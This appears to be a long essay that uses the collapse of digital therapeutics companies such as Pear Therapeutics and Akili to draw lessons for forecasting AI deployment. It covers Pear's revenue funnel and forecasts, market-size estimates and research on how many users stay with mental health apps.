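# Forecasting AI deployment: lessons from the rise and fall of digital therapeutics

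## What digital therapeutics were and what happened to the companies

Digital therapeutics are software products, mostly smartphone apps, that claim to prevent, manage or treat a disease and offer clinical evidence for the claim. Between about 2017 and 2022 they attracted billions of dollars of investment and many confident forecasts. Most of the best-known companies then went bankrupt or sold for a small fraction of their earlier valuations. Several of the products had done well in clinical trials, and American regulators had allowed their sale, but insurers mostly declined to pay for them. This history is useful to anyone forecasting how generative AI will spread through health care and other services, because people often treat good trial results and regulatory authorization as proof that a technology is ready.

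### Terms

*Pear Therapeutics' Failure*, a 2023 Stanford business school case study by Tai, Goh and colleagues, traces the phrase "digital therapeutics" to a 2015 paper by Cameron Sepah and colleagues on an online programme for preventing diabetes. Governments never agreed on a definition. As of 2023 South Korea had an official one, while the United States, Germany and Britain generally treated the products as ordinary medical devices. A digital therapeutic differs from the thousands of other health apps in what its maker claims it does. Big Health, for example, needs evidence because it claims that its software treats a disorder, insomnia. The software delivers cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured therapy that works on habits of thought and behaviour.

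A prescription digital therapeutic needs authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and patients can get it only with a clinician's prescription. The standard example is reSET, an app for adults in outpatient treatment for drug and alcohol problems, which Pear Therapeutics brought to market in 2018. The 12-week programme combines cognitive behavioural therapy with contingency management, a method that rewards patients for progress such as staying off drugs. Wellness apps don't claim to treat a disease, so most medical device rules don't apply to them. The best known is Headspace, which began as a library of guided meditations.

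These categories depend on what a company claims its product does and how patients get it, so products in different categories may have nearly identical code. Akili Interactive, a Boston company, made EndeavorRx, a prescription video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In June 2023 it used the same technology in EndeavorOTC, which adults could download from Apple's app store without seeing a doctor.

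FDA clearance is permission to sell a medical device. Under the most common procedure, 510(k), the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A product with no such equivalent goes through a longer procedure called De Novo. Clearance does not oblige anyone to pay for the product. Patients' care is paid for by insurers, employers, and public programmes such as Medicare (mainly for people over 65) and Medicaid (for people on low incomes). These are known as payers, and a payer's decision to pay for a product is called coverage. Private insurers each decide for themselves, and Tai and colleagues note that many wait to see what Medicare does.

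In July 2026 the FDA cleared Motivista, a 16-week app from the New York company Click Therapeutics for the "negative" symptoms of schizophrenia, such as low motivation and social withdrawal. According to the FDA (2026), the main trial randomly assigned 227 people to Motivista and 230 to a control group. The control group used a different app that demanded similar daily attention but didn't include the treatment. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, so the treatment probably caused any difference at the end. According to *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* (Kuntz, 2026), symptoms improved by 6.8 points on a clinical scale with Motivista and by 4.2 points with the control app.

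Because patients with the dummy app also improved, the benefit of the treatment is the 2.6-point gap between the two groups. pharmaphorum's *Click claims FDA okay for first-in-class schizophrenia DTx* (2026) mistakenly gives the advantage over the control group as 4.2 points, which is the control group's own improvement. To compare trials that use different scales, researchers calculate an effect size by dividing the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely patients' scores vary. Motivista's effect size was 0.36, which implies a standard deviation of about seven points and which most researchers would call small to moderate.

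Generative AI means models, such as large language models, that produce text or other content in reply to open-ended requests. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a generative AI product for any purpose. A purpose-built chatbot is a conversational program for one health use, and it does not have to be generative. For example, Woebot, which its maker closed in 2025, relied mainly on scripted replies.

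The last distinction is between capability, what a technology can do in a test, and deployment, its actual and continuing use in a service. Click's trial measured capability. Its staff screened 1,205 people to find the 457 participants, left out anyone in psychotherapy or without stable housing, and sent participants messages prompting them to keep using the app. The trial therefore gives a forecaster only a little evidence about deployment, such as whether psychiatrists will prescribe Motivista and whether patients will still open it in the tenth week with no trial staff watching.

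### What investors bought

Digital therapeutics were attractive because a company might charge drug prices for a product with the costs of software. A new medicine takes years to develop and can fail late if it turns out to be toxic. An app has almost no risk of toxicity, reaches the market by the lighter route for medical devices, and costs almost nothing to copy for one more patient. If insurers paid for it as they pay for branded medicines, the profit margins would be very high. Tai and colleagues report that many makers preferred each app to have its own drug code and price, and to be handled like a pill by the companies that manage drug benefits for insurers.

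Pear took the analogy with drugs further than anyone. Corey McCann, its co-founder and chief executive, talked of building the "Genentech of digital therapeutics", after the biotechnology pioneer. Pear ran trials, sought FDA authorisation for specific diseases and charged accordingly. Somryst, its nine-week insomnia programme, cost consumers around $899 out of pocket, when people expected apps to be free or cheap.

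The companies' costs were also higher than expected, even though these, unlike payers' decisions, were supposed to be within their control. Copying an app may be free, but like drug companies, they had to pay for trials, regulatory filings and a sales force to visit doctors and insurers. In 2022 Pear spent $48 million on research and $79.6 million on selling and administration, against revenue of $12.7 million.

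Few people in the field expected this in 2021. Rock Health, a digital health investment and research firm, thought Pear was "well positioned" to expand, either by buying other products or by supplying the technical platform for other companies' products. Its commentary, *Pear going public via SPAC*, focused on the platform and barely covered who would pay.

### The course of events

Pear was founded in 2013. In 2017 its reSET became the first digital therapeutic to win FDA clearance, and Pear followed it with reSET-O, for opioid addiction, in 2019 and Somryst in 2020. The FDA cleared EndeavorRx in the same year.

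The first large failure, Proteus Digital Health, came while enthusiasm for digital therapeutics was still rising. The company had spent almost two decades on a sensor small enough to swallow with a pill, which worked with a skin patch to record whether patients took their medicine. It had raised more than $420 million (Shen, 2020, *Digital healthcare is all the rage in COVID-19 times*), and investors had once valued it at $1.5 billion. On 15 June 2020 it filed for Chapter 11, the American bankruptcy procedure under which a company can reorganise or sell itself. Otsuka, a Japanese drug maker, bought its technology that August for $15 million. Some Proteus shareholders objected and asked for a slower liquidation, according to Otsuka's lawyers, DLA Piper (2020), but the judge approved the sale. The press called Proteus a digital therapeutics company, although its sensor did not itself treat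 patients.

Digital therapeutics peaked in 2021. In June, Pear agreed to merge with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell company that raises money on the stock exchange and then merges with a private business to take it public. The deal valued Pear at about $1.6 billion. Headspace merged that year with Ginger, a provider of online coaching and therapy, at a combined value of $3 billion. Akili also went public through a SPAC in 2022, at a value of roughly $1 billion.

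BioWorld, a trade publication, dated the crash to 2023, after companies had been "flying high" in 2022, but Pear had already made two rounds of redundancies in 2022. Pear filed for bankruptcy on 7 April 2023, and six weeks later an auction split its assets among four buyers (Rychlewski, 2023). Nox Health, a sleep company, paid $3.9 million for Somryst, and Harvest Bio paid $2.03 million for the addiction apps and most of the unfinished products. Click bought the patents behind Pear's development platform for $70,000, and Welt, another maker of digital health products, bought a migraine programme for $50,000. The sales raised $6.05 million in total, less than a fifth of the $32 million that Pear owed.

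Akili's decline took longer. It laid off nearly a third of its staff in January 2023, gave up the prescription business that September and received a delisting notice from Nasdaq in October. BioPharma Dive reported that Akili agreed in May 2024 to sell itself for about $34 million, or 43 cents a share, to Virtual Therapeutics, which makes virtual reality products for mental wellness at work. A week earlier, Click had bought the assets of Better Therapeutics, whose app delivered CBT to people with type 2 diabetes. Better Therapeutics had cut 35% of its staff in March 2023 and had since lost its stock market listing.

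Headspace lasted even longer. In the summer of 2026, a filing with Massachusetts regulators showed that Sword Health, best known for remote physical therapy, planned to buy it. Pennic (2026), in *Sword Acquires Headspace in All-Cash Deal Worth Up to $300M*, reported a signed agreement in September, with completion due by the start of the fourth quarter.

| Company | Main product | Peak valuation | Final price | Price as share of peak |
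|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteus | Sensor that records pill-taking | $1.5 billion | $15 million (2020) | 1% |
| Pear | Prescription apps for addiction and insomnia | $1.6 billion (2021) | $6.05 million (2023) | 0.4% |
| Akili | Prescription video game for ADHD | about $1 billion (2022) | $34 million (2024) | 3% |
| Headspace | Meditation app, later coaching and therapy | $3 billion (2021) | up to $300 million (2026) | up to 10% |

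The peak figures are somewhat doubtful. Pear's $1.6 billion valuation included about $400 million of cash expected from the merger. Marvin (2021), in *Thimble Point Acquisition Corp. (THMA) to Combine with Pear Therapeutics*, valued the business itself at $1.19 billion, more than nine times the revenue forecast for 2023. Most of the cash never arrived, because shareholders in a SPAC may take their money back when it merges. The plan, in Goodwin's *Pear Therapeutics to Become a Public Company Through $1.6 Billion Business Combination* (2021), counted on $276 million from the SPAC's own fund and $125 million from other investors. When trading began in December, Goodwin (2021) reported proceeds of about $175 million. If the other investors paid in full, the SPAC's shareholders had withdrawn roughly four-fifths of their money rather than invest it in Pear at the $1.6 billion valuation.

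The money investors put in is a more reliable measure. Pear raised $268 million from private investors and $175 million from the merger, and its assets sold for a little over one cent per dollar raised. Proteus's assets sold for less than four cents per dollar. Headspace's valuation fell by nine-tenths, but it may still return most of the money it raised itself. The pharmaphorum article *Sword Health buys Headspace in $200m to $300m deal* (2026) puts that total at $320 million, which excludes whatever Ginger's backers had invested.

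### What survived

Pear's addiction apps are still for sale and may still be in use. McCann's new company, Harvest Bio, bought them at the auction and sold them in December 2023 to PursueCare, an online addiction clinic, which relaunched them in 2024. PursueCare's chief executive told Bloomberg (2023) that the clinic would do better than Pear because it already had contracts with the largest insurers. *XRHealth Acquires PursueCare to Bridge Immersive VR Therapy* (Pennic, 2026) reports that XRHealth, which delivers treatment through virtual reality headsets and phones, bought PursueCare and the apps in November 2026. In July, XRHealth had also bought Swing Therapeutics, the maker of a prescription fibromyalgia app called Stanza, along with Swing's online clinic.

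In both purchases, the software was paired with doctors and therapists whose time insurers already know how to pay for. Pear had wanted to sell the app on its own at a drug's price. Under its new owners, the app is more like a piece of clinic equipment, which is a more modest business. Tai and colleagues had noted in 2023 that clinical services had well-established routes to payment, but at lower rates than drugs.

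Click is the main company still pursuing something like Pear's original plan, and its clearance for Motivista is the best news the prescription model has had in years. The FDA received the application in December 2025 and decided on 30 July 2026, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), but Click did not announce the result until 5 October. Motivista is the first treatment of any kind that the FDA has authorised specifically for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia. An earlier schizophrenia app, which Pear developed with the drug company Novartis, did no better than a placebo app in a trial of 112 people, so a positive result in a larger trial was far from certain.

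Yet a forecaster should give the clearance little weight as a sign of commercial success, because Pear and Akili also won clearance. Boehringer Ingelheim, the German drug company that had developed Motivista with Click, transferred the commercial rights to Click earlier in 2026 and, TechTarget reported, invested $50 million as part of the transfer. A large drug company with its own sales force thus chose to own part of Click rather than sell the app. Like Pear in 2018, Click still has to persuade payers to cover its product. Its chief commercial officer told reporters that the product offers the kind of value that payers and Medicaid programmes "should want to cover".

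Companies that sell non-prescription products to employers and health plans have fared better. DarioHealth, which offers programmes for diabetes, joint pain and mental health, persuades an employer or health plan to pay and then contacts its members directly. Big Health works similarly. Sword, which combines software and motion sensors with human physical therapists, bought a competitor, Kaia Health, in January 2026. It was valued at $4 billion when it later agreed to buy Headspace, partly for its list of 20,000 corporate clients. Sword has also moved into generative AI with a mental health chatbot called Dawn, which it began selling directly to consumers in March. Services built around human clinicians found buyers too. *‘A game changer’* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that Universal Health Services, an American hospital chain, completed its $835 million purchase of Talkspace, which connects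 patients with therapists online, in August 2026.

### Which part of the field went bust

It is fair to call the prescription model a bust. Pear, Akili and Better Therapeutics all set out to sell software that doctors would prescribe and insurers would pay for. All three went public, and none survived as an independent company. After Akili switched to direct sales, the nonprescription version of its game brought in more money than the prescription version had, although neither came close to covering the company's costs.

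The word fits the wider field less well. Companies there lost value, merged, or changed what they sold, and some are now buying the others. Prescriptions were not the whole trouble, since Headspace lost nine-tenths of its paper value without depending on them. Some of the fall must therefore reflect the general collapse in the valuations of young technology companies from their 2021 levels, and McCann blamed market conditions as well as insurers when Pear went under. Selling to employers kept companies alive but did not make them reliably profitable. DarioHealth's loss in 2022 was more than twice its revenue.

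A forecast that uses this episode as a precedent depends on which companies it counts. The reference class is the set of past cases from which forecasters draw a prediction, and the base rate is the frequency of an outcome within that set. If the reference class is the listed makers of prescription apps, the base rate of failure is close to 100%. Including the companies that sold to employers lowers it considerably. An AI product that needs a doctor's signature and a new kind of insurance payment resembles Pear, but Pear's failure is weaker evidence about a product that employers buy as a staff benefit or that people simply open on their phones.

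In either case, the useful detail is in the steps between a promising product and a lasting benefit that someone pays for. These steps form a funnel, and each one loses some of the people who reached it. The losses compound, so if half of the people drop out at each of five steps, only about three in a hundred reach the end, even though no single step looks disastrous. With a prescription app, a clinician first has to write the prescription and the patient has to activate it. The patient must then keep using the app and improve more than they would have without it. A payer has to agree to cover it. Regulators affect how quickly the product can reach patients and how quickly it can change after that, and clinic staff need time to make it part of their work. The failures are easiest to follow in that order, beginning with the numbers that the companies and their analysts expected at the end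 of the funnel.

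## What the companies and analysts forecast, and what came of it

Pear's forecasts are the best to compare with outcomes because the company published its assumptions for each step as well as the total. In July 2021 Thimble Point Acquisition Corp. (2021), the SPAC that was about to merge with Pear, filed an investor presentation with the US securities regulator. In it, Pear projected that in 2023 doctors would write at least 150,000 prescriptions for its three apps and its revenue would reach $125 million. Its product sales in 2020 were $149,000. Most of its earlier revenue had come from two agreements with Novartis, both of which had ended.

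### How Pear reached $125 million

Pear had a figure for each of the four things its revenue depended on: how many prescriptions doctors wrote, what share of them patients activated (the fulfilment rate), how many of the activated prescriptions a payer covered, and how much of the list price remained after discounts and rebates.

| | 2021 projected | 2021 actual | 2022 projected | 2023 projected |
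|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 12,500 | over 14,000 | 50,000–60,000 | 150,000–190,000 |
| Fulfilment rate | 50% | about 51% | 50–65% | 75% |
| Share covered by a payer | 40–50% | not published | 50–65% | 70–90% |
| Discounts and rebates | 8% | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| Revenue | $4 million | $4.2 million | $22 million | $125 million |

At the midpoint of each range, prescriptions had to rise almost 14-fold in two years, the fulfilment rate by half and the covered share by nearly four-fifths, while deeper discounts took about 15% off the price. Together, these changes multiply revenue by about 31, from $4 million to roughly $125 million.

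A bigger sales force might have delivered the extra prescriptions, but the rest of the growth required Pear to collect far more money from each one. Bringing in $125 million from 150,000 prescriptions meant collecting about $833 on each. In 2021 Pear's product sales were $3.7 million on just over 14,000 prescriptions, or about $268 each. At that rate, 150,000 prescriptions would have brought in about $40 million. At the merger's multiple of revenue, Pear would have been worth about $390 million, a third of the agreed value.

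Pear gave reasons for each improvement it forecast. It argued that more spending should produce more prescriptions, because doctors had already written more than 20,000 for the addiction apps when Pear had only 20 sales representatives and a small marketing budget. But Pear was assuming that the next clinics would be as keen as the first. In 2021, about 550 clinicians prescribed its products, writing about 25 prescriptions each. At that rate, Pear would have needed nearly 6,000 prescribers by 2023 to meet its forecast.

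The assumptions also conflicted. The middle of the ranges gives 102,000 paid prescriptions in 2023, so to reach $125 million Pear needed an average of about $1,225 per prescription after discounts, or $1,570 before them. The list price was $1,665 for the addiction apps and $900 for Somryst, so nearly nine in ten of the paid prescriptions had to be for addiction. Yet Pear supported its higher fulfilment rate partly by noting that insomnia patients activate more of their prescriptions than addiction patients do. If paid prescriptions had been split evenly between addiction and insomnia, Pear would have reached its target only if prescriptions and coverage both came out near the top of their ranges.

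Pear also did not achieve the "software-like margins" it had led investors to expect. In 2021 it spent $5.2 million, including pharmacy fees, royalties and hosting, to deliver products that brought in $3.7 million. The margin turned positive in early 2022, but Pear's total operating costs that year were about $136 million. At that level of spending, it would have lost money even with the revenue projected for 2023.

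### A warning before the merger

Outsiders could see the weakness at the time. In November 2021, about two weeks before Thimble Point's scheduled shareholder vote, the trade magazine MM+M (2021) compared Pear's list price with its revenue. If Pear received $1,665 for each prescription, $4 million would mean about 2,400 sales, fewer than one in five of the 12,500 prescriptions it expected. Either payers were refusing most of the time, or Pear was giving large discounts, or it was giving the app away. The magazine called the 2023 target "quite a feat" and predicted that Pear might lower its guidance after the deal closed. Pear did not respond to its request for comment.

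The magazine also mentioned that Sandoz, then Novartis's generic drug business, had taken on the worldwide launch of the two addiction apps in 2018 and handed the rights back about 18 months later. A large drug seller had already tried to sell the products that Pear now planned to sell with its own, much smaller team.

When Pear's 2021 results came out the following March, Fierce Biotech's *Pear Therapeutics ripens after SPAC pact, predicts quintupling of revenue in 2022* (2022) reported that the company had "inched past nearly all of its predictions". Discounts and rebates were the exception. The accounts that Pear Therapeutics (2022) published that month show that they took 18% instead of the projected 8%. That was already close to the level Pear had planned for 2023, when it expected several times as many people to have coverage. Revenue passed $4 million only because it included $460,000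 from collaborations and licences. Product sales fell slightly short, even though doctors wrote at least 12% more prescriptions than planned.

### What became of a hundred prescriptions

Pear illustrated its business with a hypothetical hundred prescriptions, of which patients activate 50 and payers pay for 25. The first real figures, for the first quarter of 2022, were close to this. Doctors wrote about 9,200 prescriptions, patients activated 57% of them, and Pear received payment for half of those, at an average price of $1,353. Pear was therefore paid for 28 or 29 of every hundred prescriptions written.

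Pear's four numbers should multiply to give its sales. Multiplying them gives about 5,240 activated prescriptions, 2,620 paid ones and $3.55 million of revenue, which is about $800,000, or 29%, more than the $2.75 million Pear reported.

An analyst asked about the difference on the earnings call. Chris Guiffre, the finance chief, replied that accounting rules made the company defer some of its revenue and that it also made adjustments for discounts, according to the transcript from Pear Therapeutics (2022). Guiffre gave no amounts, but the quarterly report from Pear Therapeutics (2022) has some detail on the deferral and the adjustments. Pear attributed part of each sale to the dashboard clinicians use to follow their patients, and it recorded that part gradually over the length of the prescription. It also subtracted the cost of the rewards that patients earn in the addiction apps.

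Deferral can't easily explain the whole gap. Pear's balance sheet showed $421,000 of deferred revenue at the end of 2021, so that balance would have had to almost triple in three months to absorb $800,000. Rewards and later rebates probably explain much of the rest, but the split is unknown without the amounts. The split matters when forecasting from these measures because a deferral only postpones revenue, whereas Pear never gets a rebate back.

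Pear's 57% includes both patients who opened the app and contracts that guaranteed payment. Some states and health systems bought access in bulk, through what Pear called access agreements. For these, Pear calculated an "imputed" number of prescriptions from the revenue and added it to the number that doctors had written. It also counted a prescription as fulfilled if a customer was contractually bound to pay and Pear had recognised the revenue, whether or not a patient had begun treatment.

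Bulk deals would thus have made the activation and payment rates for ordinary prescriptions look better than they were. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,200 prescriptions were imputed and that customers had paid for all of them. Patients would then have activated 52% of the other 8,200, and payers would have paid for 38% of those activated. Pear did not publish the actual number of imputed prescriptions. It attributed most of the quarter's growth in sales to access agreements. In a filing later that year, reproduced by CapEdge (2022), it told investors that these agreements would remain its main source of revenue until it could rely on ordinary insurance payment.

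### The guidance for 2022

Pear kept its 2021 projection of $22 million in revenue for 2022. In May it added a range for each step, as MedTech Dive (2022) reported: 50,000 to 60,000 prescriptions, fulfilment and payment rates of 50 to 65% each, and an average price of $1,150 to $1,350. The midpoints give $22.7 million, so the guidance looked moderate, but the low ends give only $14.4 million and the high ends $34 million. None of the ranges is very wide, but multiplied together they make the best case more than twice the worst.

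Using only the first quarter's accounts, a reader could have made a better forecast than Pear's guidance. Reported sales that quarter were 77% of what the four measures implied, and applying that ratio to the midpoints of Pear's ranges gives about $17.6 million for the year. Simply multiplying the first quarter's sales by four gives $11 million, which is closer to Pear's actual product sales of $10.4 million.

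Pear later cut its guidance to $14–16 million, roughly what the bottom of the ranges implied, and then missed that too, as Ravindranath (2023) reported in a newsletter for the health news site STAT. Total revenue was $12.7 million. Tai and colleagues reproduce Pear's breakdown, in which $900,000 came from developing a sleep app for the Japanese company SoftBank and $1.4 million from a pilot with one state's Medicaid programme. Pear's operating loss was $123.4 million, nearly ten times its revenue.

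Pear's troubles may have caused some of the shortfall as well as resulting from it. Its two rounds of layoffs began in July, and a shrinking company would struggle to find thousands of new prescribers. But in the first quarter, before any layoffs, Pear received $299 per prescription, slightly above the $268 of 2021 and far below the $833 it needed.

On 17 March 2023 Pear withdrew its guidance for both 2022 and 2023, according to BioWorld (2023). It filed for bankruptcy three weeks later, so there was never a full year of results to compare with the $125 million forecast.

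### Covered lives and addressable markets

Before Pear published payment rates, it asked investors to follow its "covered lives", the people whose health plans had agreed in some form to make a product available. Pear counted about 3 million covered lives at the beginning of 2021. The count reached about 25 million by July, after a contract with the drug benefit manager Prime Therapeutics took effect, and nearly 32 million by the end of the year. Pear expected 100 to 120 million by the beginning of 2023. That target did not look outlandish, because a single contract with one of the largest benefit managers could add 30 to 50 million, Medicaid covered about 74 million people, and Medicare covered about 60 million.

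But a covered life is only a potential customer. Most covered people have neither an addiction nor chronic insomnia, and those who do still have to get a prescription and activate it. Even then, Pear warned in its filings, eligibility for coverage did not guarantee payment in every case. MM+M had also noted in its article that many employers pay for their staff's health care themselves and hire an insurer only to administer it. These employers have to opt in before their staff get the benefit. Livongo, a digital health company that also sold to employers, separated these staff from people whose insurer could decide on its own, but Pear did not.

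In 2021 Pear's product sales were about 12 cents per covered life. Covered lives rose tenfold that year, yet in the first quarter of 2022 payers paid for half of the activated prescriptions, only the top of the 40 to 50% range that Pear had assumed for 2021 before most of that growth. In March 2022 Pear repeated its target of 100 to 120 million covered lives, now for the end of that year. In May it stopped reporting the number. McCann said it had become complicated to track because patients could now get the apps either through their drug benefit or as medical equipment. Pear gave analysts the payment rate instead, a much better measure, but not until five months after the merger.

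The "total addressable market", the revenue a company would earn if everyone who could use its product bought it, is even further from actual sales. Pear put the figure for prescription digital therapeutics in the United States at $250 billion. For its existing apps, it more cautiously counted only people who had a diagnosis and were already in treatment, about 2 million for addiction and 5.1 million for insomnia. One prescription for each of them at list price would be worth about $7.9 billion.

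The 150,000 prescriptions are about 2% of 7.1 million patients, which sounds cautious and therefore persuasive, but almost any sales target is a small percentage of a large enough population. The 14,000 prescriptions of 2021 were 0.2% of the same patients, and the size of the population doesn't explain how a company gets from 0.2% to 2%. Pear also calculated that it needed to reach only 1.5% of addiction patients to earn $50 million from them. This assumed that patients would activate every prescription and that payers would pay the full $1,665 each time. At the $299 that Pear collected in early 2022, it would have needed to reach more than 8%.

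### Akili's downloads and subscribers

Few downloads of Akili's nonprescription game, EndeavorOTC, led to a payment, even though insurers played no part. The game was free to download, and users paid inside the app. Akili counted 126,000 downloads and 4,170 paying subscribers, or about one subscriber for every thirty downloads.

Tai and colleagues list in-app prices from $24.99 to $129.99, so one purchase from each subscriber would have brought in between about $104,000 and $542,000. Renewals would have added to that, but the revenue would still have been far below the roughly $1 billion at which investors had valued Akili in 2022. The downloads show that Akili could attract interest, which Pear found harder. But they would have been as misleading as covered lives for forecasting income, because a free download doesn't commit anyone to buying.

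One advantage of downloads was that Akili could see within weeks how many led to a purchase and adjust its plans, whereas Pear waited years for insurers and other payers to decide on coverage.

### A market forecast that came true

Analysts also forecast the size of the whole field. In 2017 Grand View Research, a firm that sells market reports, forecast that digital therapeutics would be a $9.3 billion market by 2025. A 2026 estimate puts it at $10.95 billion. That looks unusually close for a forecast made eight years ahead in a new industry, especially since Pear, Akili and Better Therapeutics all collapsed in the meantime.

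The explanation is probably that the forecast market included little of what those companies sold. Tai and colleagues cite a Grand View estimate of $5 billion for 2022. Pear's revenue that year was about a quarter of one percent of that, and adding DarioHealth's $27.7 million brings the total to less than 1%. Larger companies that manage chronic diseases for employers could account for some of the other $4.96 billion, and medical devices and human coaching sold alongside an app perhaps account for more of it.

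Governments and researchers never agreed on a definition of digital therapeutics, so even a single company's revenue is hard to classify. DarioHealth described its business as combining software, coaching, professional human support and medical devices. An analyst could count all of its sales as digital therapeutics, only its software sales, or none of them because its products need no prescription.

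On a broad definition of the market, Grand View's 2017 forecast was nearly right. If the market includes only apps that doctors prescribe and insurers pay for, actual sales were in the tens of millions at most in 2022, and the leading sellers were gone well before 2025. The forecast would then be too high by a factor of a hundred or more. Since its accuracy depends on a definition chosen afterwards, the forecast can't count as evidence that analysts understood the industry.

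The 2026 figure is weak evidence because it is also an estimate, since nobody adds up the sales of every company in the field. A new estimate may borrow its definition and growth rate from earlier reports. If so, its agreement with them shows that analysts are consistent with one another, but is little evidence of actual sales. For example, applying the 27% annual growth that Grand View expected to the $5 billion for 2022 gives $10.2 billion for 2025 without any further information.

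Pear's 2021 projection cited one such forecast, a market research report's estimate that the industry would grow 26.7% a year. Pear's managers argued that the company would grow faster because it led the field. At 26.7% a year, sales would grow 1.6-fold in two years, but Pear projected a 31-fold increase. The industry forecast supported almost none of that increase, though it made the projection look like a variation on an accepted trend.

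Pear's own forecast was far more useful, though far less accurate. It gave three products, a year and a revenue figure that could be checked against audited accounts. It also set out an assumption for each step, so outsiders could see by early 2022 that the problem was the money collected per prescription. A forecast that "AI in health care" will be worth some number of billions has the same flaw as Grand View's unless it specifies which products count and whose accounts will be used to check it.

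## Why most users stopped

Pear's forecast went only as far as patients activating prescriptions and payers paying for them. It did not include how many patients would still be using the app a month later, because Pear's revenue did not depend on that. But how much patients benefited depended at least partly on continued use. Most people who install a mental health app stop opening it within two weeks, so any forecast of how much such software will help patients has to allow for a very large drop in use after activation.

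### How researchers measure use

A product can look popular on one measure of use and abandoned on another. Installs count everyone who has downloaded an app. The open rate is the share of people with the app on their phones who open it on an average day. Day-30 retention is the share of new users who open it again on the thirtieth day. For programmes with a fixed course, such as Somryst, another measure is the number of modules people complete.

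Each percentage also depends on which group of people it is a share of. MoodGYM, a free Australian website, teaches CBT for depression in five modules. *A Comparison of Changes in Anxiety and Depression Symptoms of Spontaneous Users* (Christensen, Griffiths and colleagues, 2004) covers 19,607 members of the public who registered on the site between 2001 and 2003. Of these, 12,141 filled in at least one questionnaire, and 3,055 filled in the depression questionnaire at least twice. That is 16% of everyone who registered, but 25% of those who filled in any questionnaire. A developer can therefore report a higher percentage by leaving out people who registered but did nothing more.

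Measuring use on a single day also undercounts people who don't use an app daily. Someone who opens an app every Sunday has only a one in seven chance of opening it on day 30. If 3% of new users open an app on day 30, the share still using it could be 3% if all remaining users open it daily, or more than 20% if they all open it weekly.

### Leaving the product and leaving the study

*The Law of Attrition* (Eysenbach, 2005) distinguishes between people who stop using a product ("nonusage attrition") and people who leave a study of it ("dropout attrition"). Someone can delete an app in the first week and still answer every questionnaire, so a trial with few dropouts may have tested a product that many participants barely used. The "law" is Eysenbach's observation that in any trial of an online health product, a substantial share of people will stop using it or drop out.

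Trial participants can stay in a study without using the app as much as it requires. *Smartphone Apps for Anxiety, Depression Show High Uptake, Moderate Adherence* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2025) describes a pooled analysis of 79 randomised trials of apps for depression and anxiety. In those trials, 92% of participants opened the app at least once and 62% completed the minimum the trial asked for, while 19% missed the final assessment. The share who fell short on use was roughly twice the share who left the study.

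The 62% is probably too high, because only a quarter of the trials reported it. Eysenbach (2006), in *The Law of Attrition Revisited*, suspected that authors sometimes hid high attrition for fear that journals would reject their papers. Some trials also left the figure out because researchers have no agreed definitions of use, adherence or attrition. An international expert group found this lack of agreement in *Engagement and attrition in digital mental health* (Smith, Ward and colleagues, 2025), but could not settle on exact definitions either.

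### Ninety-three Android apps

Later researchers still rely on figures from *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019). The study covered 93 apps from Google's app store aimed at depression, anxiety or emotional well-being. All had at least 10,000 installs, were free to install and worked without a therapist. The usage data came from SimilarWeb, which records app use among a panel of consenting people, and covered August 2017 to July 2018. The apps' developers, who usually choose what to publish about their own products, had no role in producing the figures.

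On an average day, 4.0% of people with the median app installed opened it. Across the 59 apps with enough retention data, a median of 69.4% of the people who installed and opened an app opened it again the next day, 3.9% on day 15 and 3.3% on day 30.

| Type of app | Apps | Open rate | Minutes per user per day of use | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93 | 4.0% | 13.0 | 3.3% |
| Peer support | 2 | 17.0% | 35.1 | 8.9% |
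| Mood or symptom tracker | 22 | 6.3% | 7.3 | 6.1% |
| Mindfulness and meditation | 26 | 4.1% | 21.5 | 4.7% |
| Breathing exercises | 7 | 1.6% | 8.3 | 0.0% |
| Education about mental health | 3 | 3.0% | 3.5 | similar to breathing apps |

The other 33 apps mixed several techniques. Peer-support apps, which put users in touch with one another, did best, but there were only two. Retention among trackers varied widely, with a gap of 20 percentage points between the upper and lower quartiles at day 30, so the best quarter of trackers kept at least a fifth of their users.

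Almost all the loss came early. The share of new users who opened an app fell by more than 80% between day 1 and day 10, but only by about 20% between day 15 and day 30. Eysenbach had predicted an L-shaped curve like this when many people who sign up were never likely users and a small, steady group remains after they leave. *Did Usage of Mental Health Apps Change during COVID-19?* (Aziz, Erbad and colleagues, 2022) reports phone records that also suggest a split. Of 81 people who used a mental health app on at least two days out of 21 in 2020 and 2021, about half used it on seven days or fewer, while nearly a third used it almost every day.

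The medians describe the typical app rather than the typical user, because they count an app with 10,000 installs the same as one with ten million. *User Experience, Engagement, and Popularity in Mental Health Apps* (Kaveladze, Wasil and colleagues, 2022) examined data for 56 apps from 2020 and 2021 and found that three had two-thirds of the apps' monthly users. Baumel and colleagues found that the five most-installed apps had a higher open rate, 9.0%, but did not keep significantly more of their new users to day 30.

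### Other records of ordinary use

MoodGYM lost even more of its users over its full course. Only 97 of the 19,607 public registrants, or 0.5%, reached the last module. For *Beyond the Trial* (2018), Fleming, Bavin and colleagues searched for every published account of how people used self-help programmes for low mood or anxiety outside trials, and found 11 articles on seven products. The share of users who did something at least once ranged from 21% to 88%. Between 7% and 42% made moderate use, such as finishing about half the course or still using an app after four weeks, and between 0.5% and 28.6% finished or kept going.

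The highest figures come from two very different products. Of the people who registered for CBTPsych, a course for people who stutter and have social anxiety, 19.5% completed all seven modules, but only 267 people registered in 32 months. PTSD Coach, an app for post-traumatic stress disorder, had more than 150,000 downloads, and 41.6% of its users were still using it after one month, 28.6% after three months and 10.6% after a year. The one-month figure is far higher than the 3.3% that Baumel and colleagues found, but their definition may explain part of the difference, since they counted only people who opened an app on the thirtieth day itself.

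None of this covers prescription apps. Pear's patients had a clinician supporting them and had made the effort to activate a prescription, so they probably stayed longer than people who downloaded free apps. But patients activated only about half of the prescriptions for Pear's apps. Even if 60% of those patients had finished the course, as in one trial of Somryst, only about 30 of every 100 prescriptions would have led to a completed treatment.

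### Ordinary apps lose most people too

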